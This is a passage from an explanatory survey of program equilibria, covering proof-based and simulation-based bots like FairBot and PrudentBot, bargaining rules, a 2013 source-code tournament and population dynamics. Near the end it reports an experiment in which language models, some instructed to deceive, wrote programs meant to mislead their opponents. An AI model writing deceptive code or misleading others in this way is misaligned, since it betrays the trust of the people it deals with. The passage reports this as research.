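Even bounded FairBot is impractical, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. It also has to prove something about its opponent's code. A program can still run an opponent that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that proving something about that opponent's code may be difficult or impossible.

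A program that always simulates its opponent and copies its move never finishes when it plays against a copy of itself. To fix this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the *ε-grounded FairBot* in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, Row's program may run Column's, which may run Row's, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, counting the first. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 runs, and only about one chain in 200 has more than 50. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that move, and so on back to the first, so both programs cooperate with probability 1. This also holds if only one of the two has a positive ε.

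Against DefectBot, this lowers the program's average payoff to 1 − ε, because it cooperates and gets 0 with probability ε, and otherwise copies DefectBot's defection and gets 1. DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 2ε.

| ε | Average runs against its copy | Its payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
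| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

The loss is ε and the average number of runs is 1/ε, so halving the loss doubles the running time. The program can still be exploited, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector, but its owner can make the average loss as small as they like.

For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, ε must not be too large. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability c. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and the opponent's average payoff is

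1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c

If ε is below one half, the opponent's expected payoff rises with c, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. At one half, the opponent earns 2 whatever it does. Above one half, it does better by defecting. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of two thirds because it uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

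### What simulation can reach

Programs can also make outcomes other than mutual cooperation stable. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem* that describes all the average payoffs possible in a program equilibrium. Players can reach any combination of payoffs that they could produce by choosing their moves independently at random, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1. For example, in one equilibrium Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times out of four, so Row averages 1.5 and Column 2.25.

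Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare source code, like CliqueBot. Cooper and colleagues ask how much of the theorem still holds if programs may only simulate one another. They treat a chain of simulations as an imaginary repeated game, in which each simulated run is an earlier round. In Oesterheld's original design, a program sees only the round just before its own, which limits how it can reward or punish.

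With three players, the process may also never halt. If each run simulates each of the other two players with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs tends to grow at each step.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it is in the first round and moves immediately. If there are T, it simulates every program in each of the T earlier rounds. It gives the simulated programs the sequence with some numbers removed from the front, so they count fewer rounds. The simulations are therefore nested at most T levels deep, however many players there are. A simulated program can't detect the simulation because it doesn't receive the removed numbers.

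With shared random numbers, such programs can reach every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. If each program has only its own random numbers, simulation can still reach more combinations than Oesterheld's design did, but Cooper and colleagues prove that it cannot reach all those in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which combinations it can reach is an open question.

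This limit does not matter for the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Cooper and colleagues show that a folk theorem still holds, even without shared random numbers, for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. This Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, because defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and the opponent's cooperation adds 2.

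### When a prover meets a simulator

One player might submit FairBot and the other the ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld proved that these two programs cooperate with each other. Let q be the sentence that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whatever its random numbers are.

1. If PA proves q, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
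3. So PA proves □q → q, and by Löb's theorem PA proves q. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the other program does the same.

The simulator acts much like a copy of whichever program it faces, so FairBot can treat the match almost as if it were playing itself. So that proofs in PA can handle random choices, Oesterheld gives the simulator a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, the simulator cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof then only has to cover two cases, strings that begin with 000 and strings that don't.

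CIMCIC also cooperates with the simulator, and here the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and that implication is obvious from the simulator's code.

PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the original second test. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot nine times out of ten, so θ can be at most 0.9. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff is only 0.9.

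With these adjustments and a small enough ε, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

Oesterheld works mostly with unlimited proof searches, but the result is also useful for the bounded PrudentBot. The simulator defects against DefectBot because it runs DefectBot and copies its move, not because a search fails, so PA can prove this without assuming its own consistency, as Oesterheld notes. The simulator therefore passes the modified second test of a PrudentBot with a single budget of k symbols, once k is large enough. The argument for FairBot, using the bounded version of Löb's theorem, then shows that the two cooperate. The simulator usually has to run PrudentBot's entire proof search to find out its move. Nobody knows whether this PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy.

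## Does cooperation by proof carry over to other games?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two programs to agree on. Other games have several outcomes worth agreeing on, and the players rank them differently. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which only one of two players can have a precious item, such as custody of a child.

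| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If one player insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets the item. Otherwise nobody gets it.

### What programs can hold in place

Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, players who randomise independently can sustain any outcome that gives each at least its *threat point*, the lowest average payoff that the others can force on it. Here the threat point is 1.2. If Column insists three times out of five, Row averages 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 by insisting and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 by yielding. Any other mixture by Column would let Row do better.

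Suppose the players want Row to insist and Column to yield. Following Tennenholtz, both submit the same program:

1. If the other player's program is not an exact copy of this one, insist with probability 3/5.
2. Otherwise, insist when playing as Row and yield when playing as Column.

Two copies earn 3 and 2. A player who submits anything else averages at most 1.2, so neither gains by switching. No equilibrium can give a player less than 1.2, because a player can always submit a program that insists two times out of five, which averages 1.2 whatever the other does.

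With more players, the program contains a punishment for each possible deviator. It checks the players in order and punishes the first whose code differs. All of this depends on exact copies. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that none of the more robust approaches was enough to prove the theorem for every game with any number of players.

Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't provide a good equal division. The players' average payoffs are equal only if both insist with the same probability, and then each averages at most 1.25. If a single coin toss decided who yields, each would average 2.5, but two programs that randomise separately cannot share a coin toss.

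Kalai and colleagues solve this with a lottery the players run together. Each player puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, under a contract that gives Row the item if the numbers match and Column the item if they differ. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability averages 2.5 whatever the other picks. Programs that read each other can't use sealed envelopes, but a player could openly submit a large number that is a product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else could tell how many prime factors it has until the player revealed them.

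For any two-player game, Kalai and colleagues let each player submit a number between 0 and 1, a fallback move, and a description of a joint lottery. If the two descriptions match, the fractional part of the numbers' sum determines the lottery's outcome, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is fair if at least one player chooses its number uniformly at random. If the descriptions differ, both players make their fallback moves, which each has chosen at random in a way that holds the other to its threat point. Players can therefore sustain the payoffs of any joint lottery that gives each at least its threat point. They also remain free to play the original game without committing to anything.

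The drawback is that there are now a great many equilibria. Every division between 3–2 and 2–3 is one, and so are many outcomes that leave both players worse off. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office with a large pile of contracts, where a deal takes effect only if both parties sign the same one. They think people who can talk first will probably manage this, but find it hard to imagine people doing so without talking.

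### FairBots with different favourites

Programs that look for proofs don't need identical text, but they still need to aim at the same outcome. In the game above, there are two natural counterparts of FairBot:

- *Row-first.* As Row, insist if and only if PA proves that Column yields. As Column, yield if and only if PA proves that Row insists.
- *Column-first.* As Row, yield if and only if PA proves that Column insists. As Column, insist if and only if PA proves that Row yields.

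If both players submit Row-first, the argument for two FairBots applies, and the row player earns 3 and the column player 2. If both submit Column-first, the row player earns 2 and the column player 3. But each player may instead submit the program that aims at its own favourite outcome, so that Row-first faces Column-first.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row, using Row-first** | insist | yield | yield | yield |
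| **Column, using Column-first** | insist | yield | yield | yield |

At level 0 every box holds, so both insist. That rules out a proof that either yields, and from level 1 onwards both make their default move, which is to yield. Nobody gets the item. Being generous doesn't help: if Row submits Column-first and Column submits Row-first, both yield at level 0 and insist for ever after. The players' choice of program therefore has these payoffs:

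| | Column submits Row-first | Column submits Column-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Row submits Row-first** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row submits Column-first** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is the game the players started with, except for the order of the columns. Barasz and colleagues made the general point in 2014 that natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but don't determine how to settle it.

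A more flexible program would accept either outcome. It insists if PA proves that the other player yields, otherwise yields if PA proves that the other insists, and insists if it finds neither proof. Against its own copy it plays insist, yield, insist, insist and so on, so both copies insist and get 0. Against a program that always insists, it yields, and the other program gets 3 points.

### Bargaining without rewarding hard bargainers

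Meeting halfway between the two demands would avoid the deadlock, but it gives each player a reason to exaggerate its demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, proposed a different rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A player should accept an outcome it considers unfair if the other player gets no more from it than from the outcome the first player considers fair.

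Suppose the players can use a joint lottery, and Row thinks 3–2 is fair while Column thinks 2–3 is. Row accepts any outcome that gives Column at most 2, and Column accepts any outcome that gives Row at most 2. The best outcome they both accept is 2–2. They can reach it with a lottery in which each player gets the item 40% of the time and nobody gets it the remaining 20%.

Both players lose half a point compared with a fair coin toss, and that loss removes the incentive to exaggerate. If Row had considered 2.5–2.5 fair, Row would still have got 2 but Column would have got 2.5, so Row's larger demand hurts only Column. Yudkowsky suggests adjusting the rule slightly so that a more extreme demand also hurts the player who makes it.

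Modal agents can follow this rule if they share an ordered list of possible outcomes, an idea from Fallenstein. Each agent skips the outcomes it finds unacceptable. For any other outcome, number n on the list, it looks for a proof in PA+n that the other agent will settle on that outcome too. With the list 3–2, 2–3, 2–2, Column skips the first entry and Row skips the second. At the third, both agents find the proof they need, by Löb's theorem. They use a stronger system at each step so that they can prove the earlier searches failed.

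The agents still have to agree on the list, and its order can matter. If Row is generous enough to think 2–3 is fair and Column thinks 3–2 is fair, both players accept both outcomes, and they get whichever comes first. Players who expect this will bargain over the order instead. One suggested remedy is for each agent to draw an acceptable outcome at random in each round, favouring those it likes, with enough rounds that both will almost certainly draw the same outcome in some round.

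*Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's rule to any number of players, each with its own set of fair outcomes. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* raises a broader objection to modal combat: its results concern agents designed for particular games, when ideally cooperation would follow from general rules of reasoning. The bargaining agents above are open to this objection, since someone has to supply their list of outcomes and definition of fairness.

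### Groups that cooperate, and groups that divide a prize

The argument from Löb's theorem also works for larger groups when everyone wants the same outcome. Suppose that in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 points for each *other* player who cooperates. Each player then gets 4 points if all three cooperate and 1 if all three defect. Let each player's program cooperate if and only if PA proves that both of the others cooperate, and let E be the sentence that all three cooperate.

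1. A proof of E contains a proof that each player cooperates.
2. If those proofs exist, every program finds what it is looking for and cooperates. So PA proves □E → E.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

The argument works for a group of any size, as long as a proof that everyone cooperates is enough to make each member cooperate. (Payor's lemma gives the same result for a slightly different rule.)

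The result is also a *strong* equilibrium, meaning no group of players can do better for themselves by changing their strategies together. If one player switches to DefectBot, the other two defect, and the one who switched gets 1 instead of 4. If two players switch together, the remaining program cooperates only if both of them do, so neither can get more than 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues credit Monderer and Tennenholtz with earlier work on equilibria of this kind.

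A weaker requirement removes that protection. If each program cooperates when it can prove that at least one other player cooperates, three such programs still cooperate with each other, but two of them also cooperate when the third player submits DefectBot. That player then gets 5 and the cooperators get 2 each. Requiring a proof that every other player cooperates prevents this, but then one DefectBot in a group of a hundred stops all the others from cooperating.

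Sharing a prize is harder because there is no single E that all the players prefer. Barasz and colleagues mentioned a case in which three agents lose a prize unless a majority agrees on how to divide it. Alex Mennen extended modal combat to other games and analysed a similar case, in which three pirates have ten gold coins and each proposes a division. If at least two proposals match, that division takes effect. Otherwise, the coins go overboard.

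This game has no strong equilibrium. Whatever the pirates do, they expect at most ten coins between them, so the two who expect the fewest coins expect at most 6⅔ together. Those two can agree on a division that gives the third pirate nothing and each of them more than before. For example, from a division of 4–3–3, the second and third pirates can move to 0–5–5. The first pirate can then offer the second a division of 4–6–0, after which the third can offer the first 6–0–4, and so on.

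Programs that read each other don't change this. Two pirates can always switch to programs that unconditionally propose the same division, and two votes are enough to pass it. An ordinary equilibrium is easy to find, because when all three propose the same division, no single pirate can change the result, though two together still can.

### Equilibria that leave everyone worse off

Mennen thought the pirates were a somewhat unfair test and proposed a weaker requirement, that the equilibrium be *Pareto optimal*. This means that no other choice of strategies would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. With two players, such an equilibrium is the same as a strong equilibrium. FairBot and PrudentBot form one in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

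In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, modal combat has no equilibrium, even if players choose their agents at random. Suppose Row submits an agent from a finite list. Column can submit an agent that, at each level, makes the move that would have won one level earlier. Row's agent eventually stops changing its move, as every modal agent does, and Column's agent then beats it. Column's agent must also stop adjusting at some level to be a modal agent, but Column can choose a level by which every agent on the list has settled. If Row draws from an infinite list, some finite part of it still covers nearly all the probability, so Column can win almost every time. Row can do the same against Column, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win almost every time, which is impossible.

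Modal agents are deterministic, so Mennen defined agents that can randomise their moves and react to what is provable about other agents' probabilities. With these agents, every game has an equilibrium, because players can submit agents that play an equilibrium of the original game whatever the others do. Agents can often improve on this by playing their part in a better outcome if PA proves that the others will play theirs, and their part in the original equilibrium otherwise. If each player submits one agent instead of drawing an agent at random, there is always an equilibrium such that no other choice of one agent per player is better for everyone.

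But players can sometimes gain by drawing their agents at random. Mennen's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator gives 10 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each. If each player instead chose CooperateBot or DefectBot independently at random with equal probability, they would average 3.25. With the best probability, they would average about 3.29.

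Modal agents can reach 5 each by taking turns, in effect, at being exploited. Row chooses at random between agents X₁ and X₂, and Column between Y₁ and Y₂:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **X₂** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Row's agents use level 0 to send a signal, with X₁ playing C there and X₂ playing D. Moves at level 0 never take effect, but Column's agent can respond to them. Y₁ cooperates if and only if Row's agent played C at level 0, and Y₂ cooperates if and only if Row's agent played D there. Row's agent then does the opposite of whatever Column's agent does. As with the envelopes, neither player can bias the result alone.

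These four agents aren't in equilibrium. X₁ and X₂ both cooperate with DefectBot, so Column could get 10 every time by submitting it. Mennen fixes this with infinite lists of agents in which each agent makes more checks on its opponent than the one before. Drawing from these lists is an equilibrium and still gives each player 5.

The lists have to be infinite. Suppose there is a highest rank among the agents Row might submit, and let X be an agent of that rank. For Row to average more than 2, X must exploit some agent Y that Column might submit. Column could then replace Y with a higher-ranking agent that can tell X apart from Row's simpler agents, defects against X, and almost always gets the same result as Y against the others. Column would gain, so the original choice was not an equilibrium. For deterministic agents, then, if there is any limit on rank, neither player can average more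 than 2 in equilibrium, although 5 each is possible.

Agents of limited rank can get more than 2 by randomising their own moves. For example, two agents that each cooperate with probability 4/7 if PA proves that the other does the same, and otherwise defect, are in equilibrium and average about 3.29 each. But no equilibrium between agents of limited rank is Pareto optimal. Payoffs on the Pareto frontier of this game add up to 10, which requires one player to exploit the other every time. Agents that randomise independently would sometimes both cooperate or both defect, so only deterministic agents can reach the frontier, and deterministic agents of limited rank get no more than 2 in equilibrium. Whether every game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium when agents can randomise is an open question. Mennen finds it plausible, but is unsure what it would show about modal combat if such an equilibrium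 can require agents of unlimited rank.

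## What happens when such programs meet in tournaments and populations?

In 2013, Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in most of the examples so far. Each entrant submitted one function written in Scheme, a language in which a program can easily run another program's code. Every program played one round against each of the others, but not against a copy of itself.

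Each program had ten seconds to output a move. If it crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. A program therefore always scored higher by defecting than by failing to answer.

The tournament had 21 entries. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36, and all three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected 80% of the time. A program that reached mutual cooperation in all 20 of its matches would have scored 40 points and beaten them.

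Luck played a large part, since three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times:

| Program | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| waits nine seconds and defects, except against CooperateBot | 33 | 37.1 |
| meant to copy its opponent, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| random, defects 80% of the time (the winner) | 39 | 35.0 |
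| random, defects half the time (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

The two programs that did best in the reruns defected against almost every opponent. This worked because many of those opponents were easy to exploit. Most of the programs that cooperated with the second one would have cooperated with DefectBot too.

Because of the nine-second wait, any opponent that simulated the program twice ran out of time and scored 0 instead of 1. This lowered a rival's total without adding to the waiting program's own, which could help the program win the half-bitcoin prize for first place. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma care only about their own points, so a contest with one winner is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma.

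The more ambitious entries relied on simulation. They ran their opponent against simple test programs or against themselves, often with a timer, and at least one looked for particular words in its opponent's code. No entrant described a program that searched for proofs. One adapted PrudentBot to use simulation instead of proof, but the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and it scored 25.

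Simulating a random program is unreliable, because its simulated move may differ from its real one. A program that copied the winner's simulated move would have cooperated one time in five, and the winner would usually have defected in reply.

Another entrant announced beforehand that his program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but the program he submitted did the reverse. The program that led the reruns cooperated with CooperateBot, a move meant to trick entries like his. As a result, it scored one point less against each of the three CooperateBots than it would have by defecting.

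The tournament shows how hard it was to write a working simulator in a few weeks, and how well defection does against weak opponents. It didn't test FairBot or PrudentBot, because nobody entered a version of either that used proofs.

### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues calculated what happens when players can choose only from a fixed list of programs, a few of them taken from Mennen's tournament. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point, but it now raises the opponent's by 3 points instead of 2, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

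The list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, bounded FairBot, bounded CupodBot and four programs that simulate their opponents:

- *TitForTatBot* copies the move that its opponent makes against CooperateBot.
- *DBot* does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- *OBot* cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- *EBot* defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

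FairBot's matches against DBot and EBot are among those that depend on the bounded consistency problem. The main calculations assume that FairBot finds no proof and defects.

Players may also choose a program at random, with any probabilities they like. This allows infinitely many equilibria, but all of them are mixtures of 21 "extreme" ones, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs that players use | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
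|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | 16 | FairBot, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
| **Partial cooperation** | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| **No cooperation** | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with up to 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. To see how this minimum follows from the payoffs, suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability a, TitForTatBot with probability t, and FairBot otherwise. Each of these three programs earns 2 against that player, so in equilibrium no other program can earn more.

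1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two, for an average of 3a. So a can be at most 2/3.
2. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from FairBot, for an average of 2a + 3t. This must also be at most 2.
3. Under these two limits, a + t is largest when a = 2/3 and t = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot.

FairBot is needed because each of the other two can be exploited. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1/4.

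### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues used *replicator dynamics* to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when the program earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

They drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in eight, only FairBot survived. FairBot's final share was never below 15%.

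They then repeated the runs with other lists and with the opposite assumption about the undecided matches.

| Programs | Groups of equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| seven (without CupodBot) | 3 | 100% |
| the original eight | 3 | 100% |
| ten (adding two "troll" programs) | 3 | 97.5% |
| twelve (also adding CIMCIC and its mirror image, DIMDID) | 3 | 100% |
| the original eight, if FairBot finds the undecided proofs | 5 | 95.9% |

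Each troll cooperates with everyone except one program, which it recognises by its exact code. The troll that targets FairBot gives DefectBot 3 points and FairBot none. If FairBot becomes rare in a population of defectors, it earns more than they do only when it meets another FairBot, so it recovers extremely slowly. In the ten-program runs, 23 populations were still defecting when the longest simulations stopped, or 41 under the opposite assumption about the undecided matches.

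Duclaux and colleagues say that their conclusions don't depend on that assumption. This is true of the fully cooperative equilibria, but without the assumption, about 96% of populations cooperate rather than all of them.

The starting point also favours FairBot, because a random mixture of eight programs contains about one eighth FairBots on average, whereas Mennen's tournament had none. PrudentBot isn't in any of the lists, so the runs can't show whether it would displace FairBot.

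### Could cooperation drift away?

When LaVictoire announced PrudentBot in 2013, a commenter argued that evolution would lead from PrudentBots to defection:

1. PrudentBots and FairBots get 2 points from each other, so nothing stops FairBots from spreading by chance. Biologists call this *neutral drift*.
2. FairBots and CooperateBots also get 2 points from each other, so CooperateBots can spread in the same way.
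3. Once there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots appear, exploit them and take over.

CliqueBots don't have this problem. They defect against any altered copy, so the copy does worse than they do. The commenter therefore expected a population to end in defection unless it happened to reach a clique first.

The last step can be checked with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let f, a and d be the shares of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots in a population with no other programs. Their average payoffs are:

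- FairBot: 2 − d
- CooperateBot: 2 − 2d
- DefectBot: 1 + 2a

Since the shares add up to 1, FairBot's payoff minus DefectBot's is f − a. So DefectBots do better than FairBots exactly when CooperateBots outnumber FairBots, and the commenter is right that drift can let DefectBots spread.

CooperateBots lose twice as much to DefectBots as FairBots do. As DefectBots spread, CooperateBots decline relative to FairBots until FairBots outnumber them, and then DefectBots start to decline too. Under replicator dynamics, a population of these three programs always returns to full cooperation if it contains any FairBots.

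Defection can take over only if the FairBots disappear. In a finite population this can happen by chance, either before DefectBots arrive or while DefectBots are exploiting the CooperateBots. A single new FairBot would then earn 1 against DefectBots, the same as DefectBots earn from each other, so it would have no advantage until a second FairBot appeared.

The first step is doubtful too. PrudentBots earn 3 from each CooperateBot while FairBots earn 2, so a steady supply of CooperateBots would favour PrudentBots. The commenter replied that PrudentBots fail to punish most exploitable programs. One example is the program that cooperates with every program except those with DefectBot's exact source code. PrudentBots cooperate with it, so it can spread by drift, and a DefectBot with a comment added to its code can then exploit it.

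The runs by Duclaux and colleagues don't settle the question, because their model has no mutation or chance. A program missing at the start never appears, and programs that earn the same keep their relative shares. Drift could begin in the 955 mixed populations, because FairBots, CooperateBots and TitForTatBots all earn 2 there.

Deciding between the two sides would require a model with a finite population, in which shares also change by chance, and a rule for which programs arise by mutation and how often. Frequent DefectBot mutants would protect cooperation by keeping CooperateBots at a small disadvantage to FairBots. If such mutants were rare and the population small, CooperateBots could replace the last FairBot before any defector appeared. Which programs can arise also matters, because a population can drift only to programs that a few edits can produce.

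### When programs have only partial information

Cooperation in these matches depends on reading the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied matches in which each program receives only a *belief*, a list of possible opponents with a probability for each.

A program works out what it would do against each opponent on the list. It then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution. Suppose FairBot assigns a 70% probability to facing another FairBot and 30% to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. This FairBot can now be exploited, because the real opponent may be DefectBot.

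The *transparency* of a game is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. At 0, the belief is the same whoever the opponent is, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. For values in between, Duclaux and colleagues tried beliefs that confuse programs that make similar moves and beliefs that confuse programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists among the eight programs.

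| Caution (α) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confusing similar moves** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Confusing similar code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below them, almost all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions fell in three narrow ranges where the belief confused similar moves. These populations kept cycling among CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

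Two FairBots cooperate only if each receives a belief that gives enough weight to programs FairBot would cooperate with. More cautious programs need more weight on such programs, and so a more precise belief. If α is 1, any doubt about whether the opponent is a defector prevents cooperation.

What the belief reveals also matters. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that makes a different move but gives the opponent the same belief as before. Then the opponent can't respond to the switch, and the argument for defection applies again. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in this case, if neither player chooses a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

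The single threshold depends on the assumption about the undecided matches. If FairBot does find those proofs, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but cooperative equilibria for the more cautious programs also appear in separate ranges at low transparency. More information therefore doesn't always make cooperation easier.

### Programs written by language models

People wrote all of the programs in Mennen's tournament. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could understand such programs, then had the models write them.

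The test asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code, so it wasn't just recognising well-known strategies by name. Mistral Small scored only 40% when it answered directly, but 80% when prompted to reason step by step. The models were less accurate on strategies that make random choices, which also caused trouble for the simulators in 2013.

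This is what TitForTatBot checks about its opponent. FairBot's check is harder because it must determine what the opponent does against FairBot itself, which may depend on what FairBot does.

In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 played each other over ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs could read each other's code, and from the second stage on, each copy could also study its opponent's previous program. Some copies had instructions simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. They also used a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

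All three types scored best against the cooperative models, which lost some points to the other two types, but not many. The deceptive models wrote most of the programs meant to mislead, yet they did not clearly outscore their opponents. (Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which programs were attempts to mislead, so those labels may contain errors.)

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit-for-tat that responded to earlier moves. With ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading code. We can therefore learn little from these results about the one-shot game, where a program can respond to its opponent only by reading the opponent's code.

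Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average scores into replicator dynamics. In the coin game, the models that only maximised their score took over whatever the starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The mix of instructions evolved here, not the programs. The calculation compares only three types, so it can't show that no other program would do better, as a program equilibrium requires.

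The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. None of the experiments used formal verification, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by language models could be formally verified. A FairBot that replaced its proof search with predictions that are 88% accurate would sometimes cooperate with a defector, and opponents could learn to write code whose behavior it predicts wrongly.

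Language models helped Duclaux and colleagues with their computer-checked proofs, but those proofs concern short, exactly defined programs, and the models were assisting researchers rather than playing a game. In the Kimi-K2 experiments, the players had to judge each other's Python code without proof.
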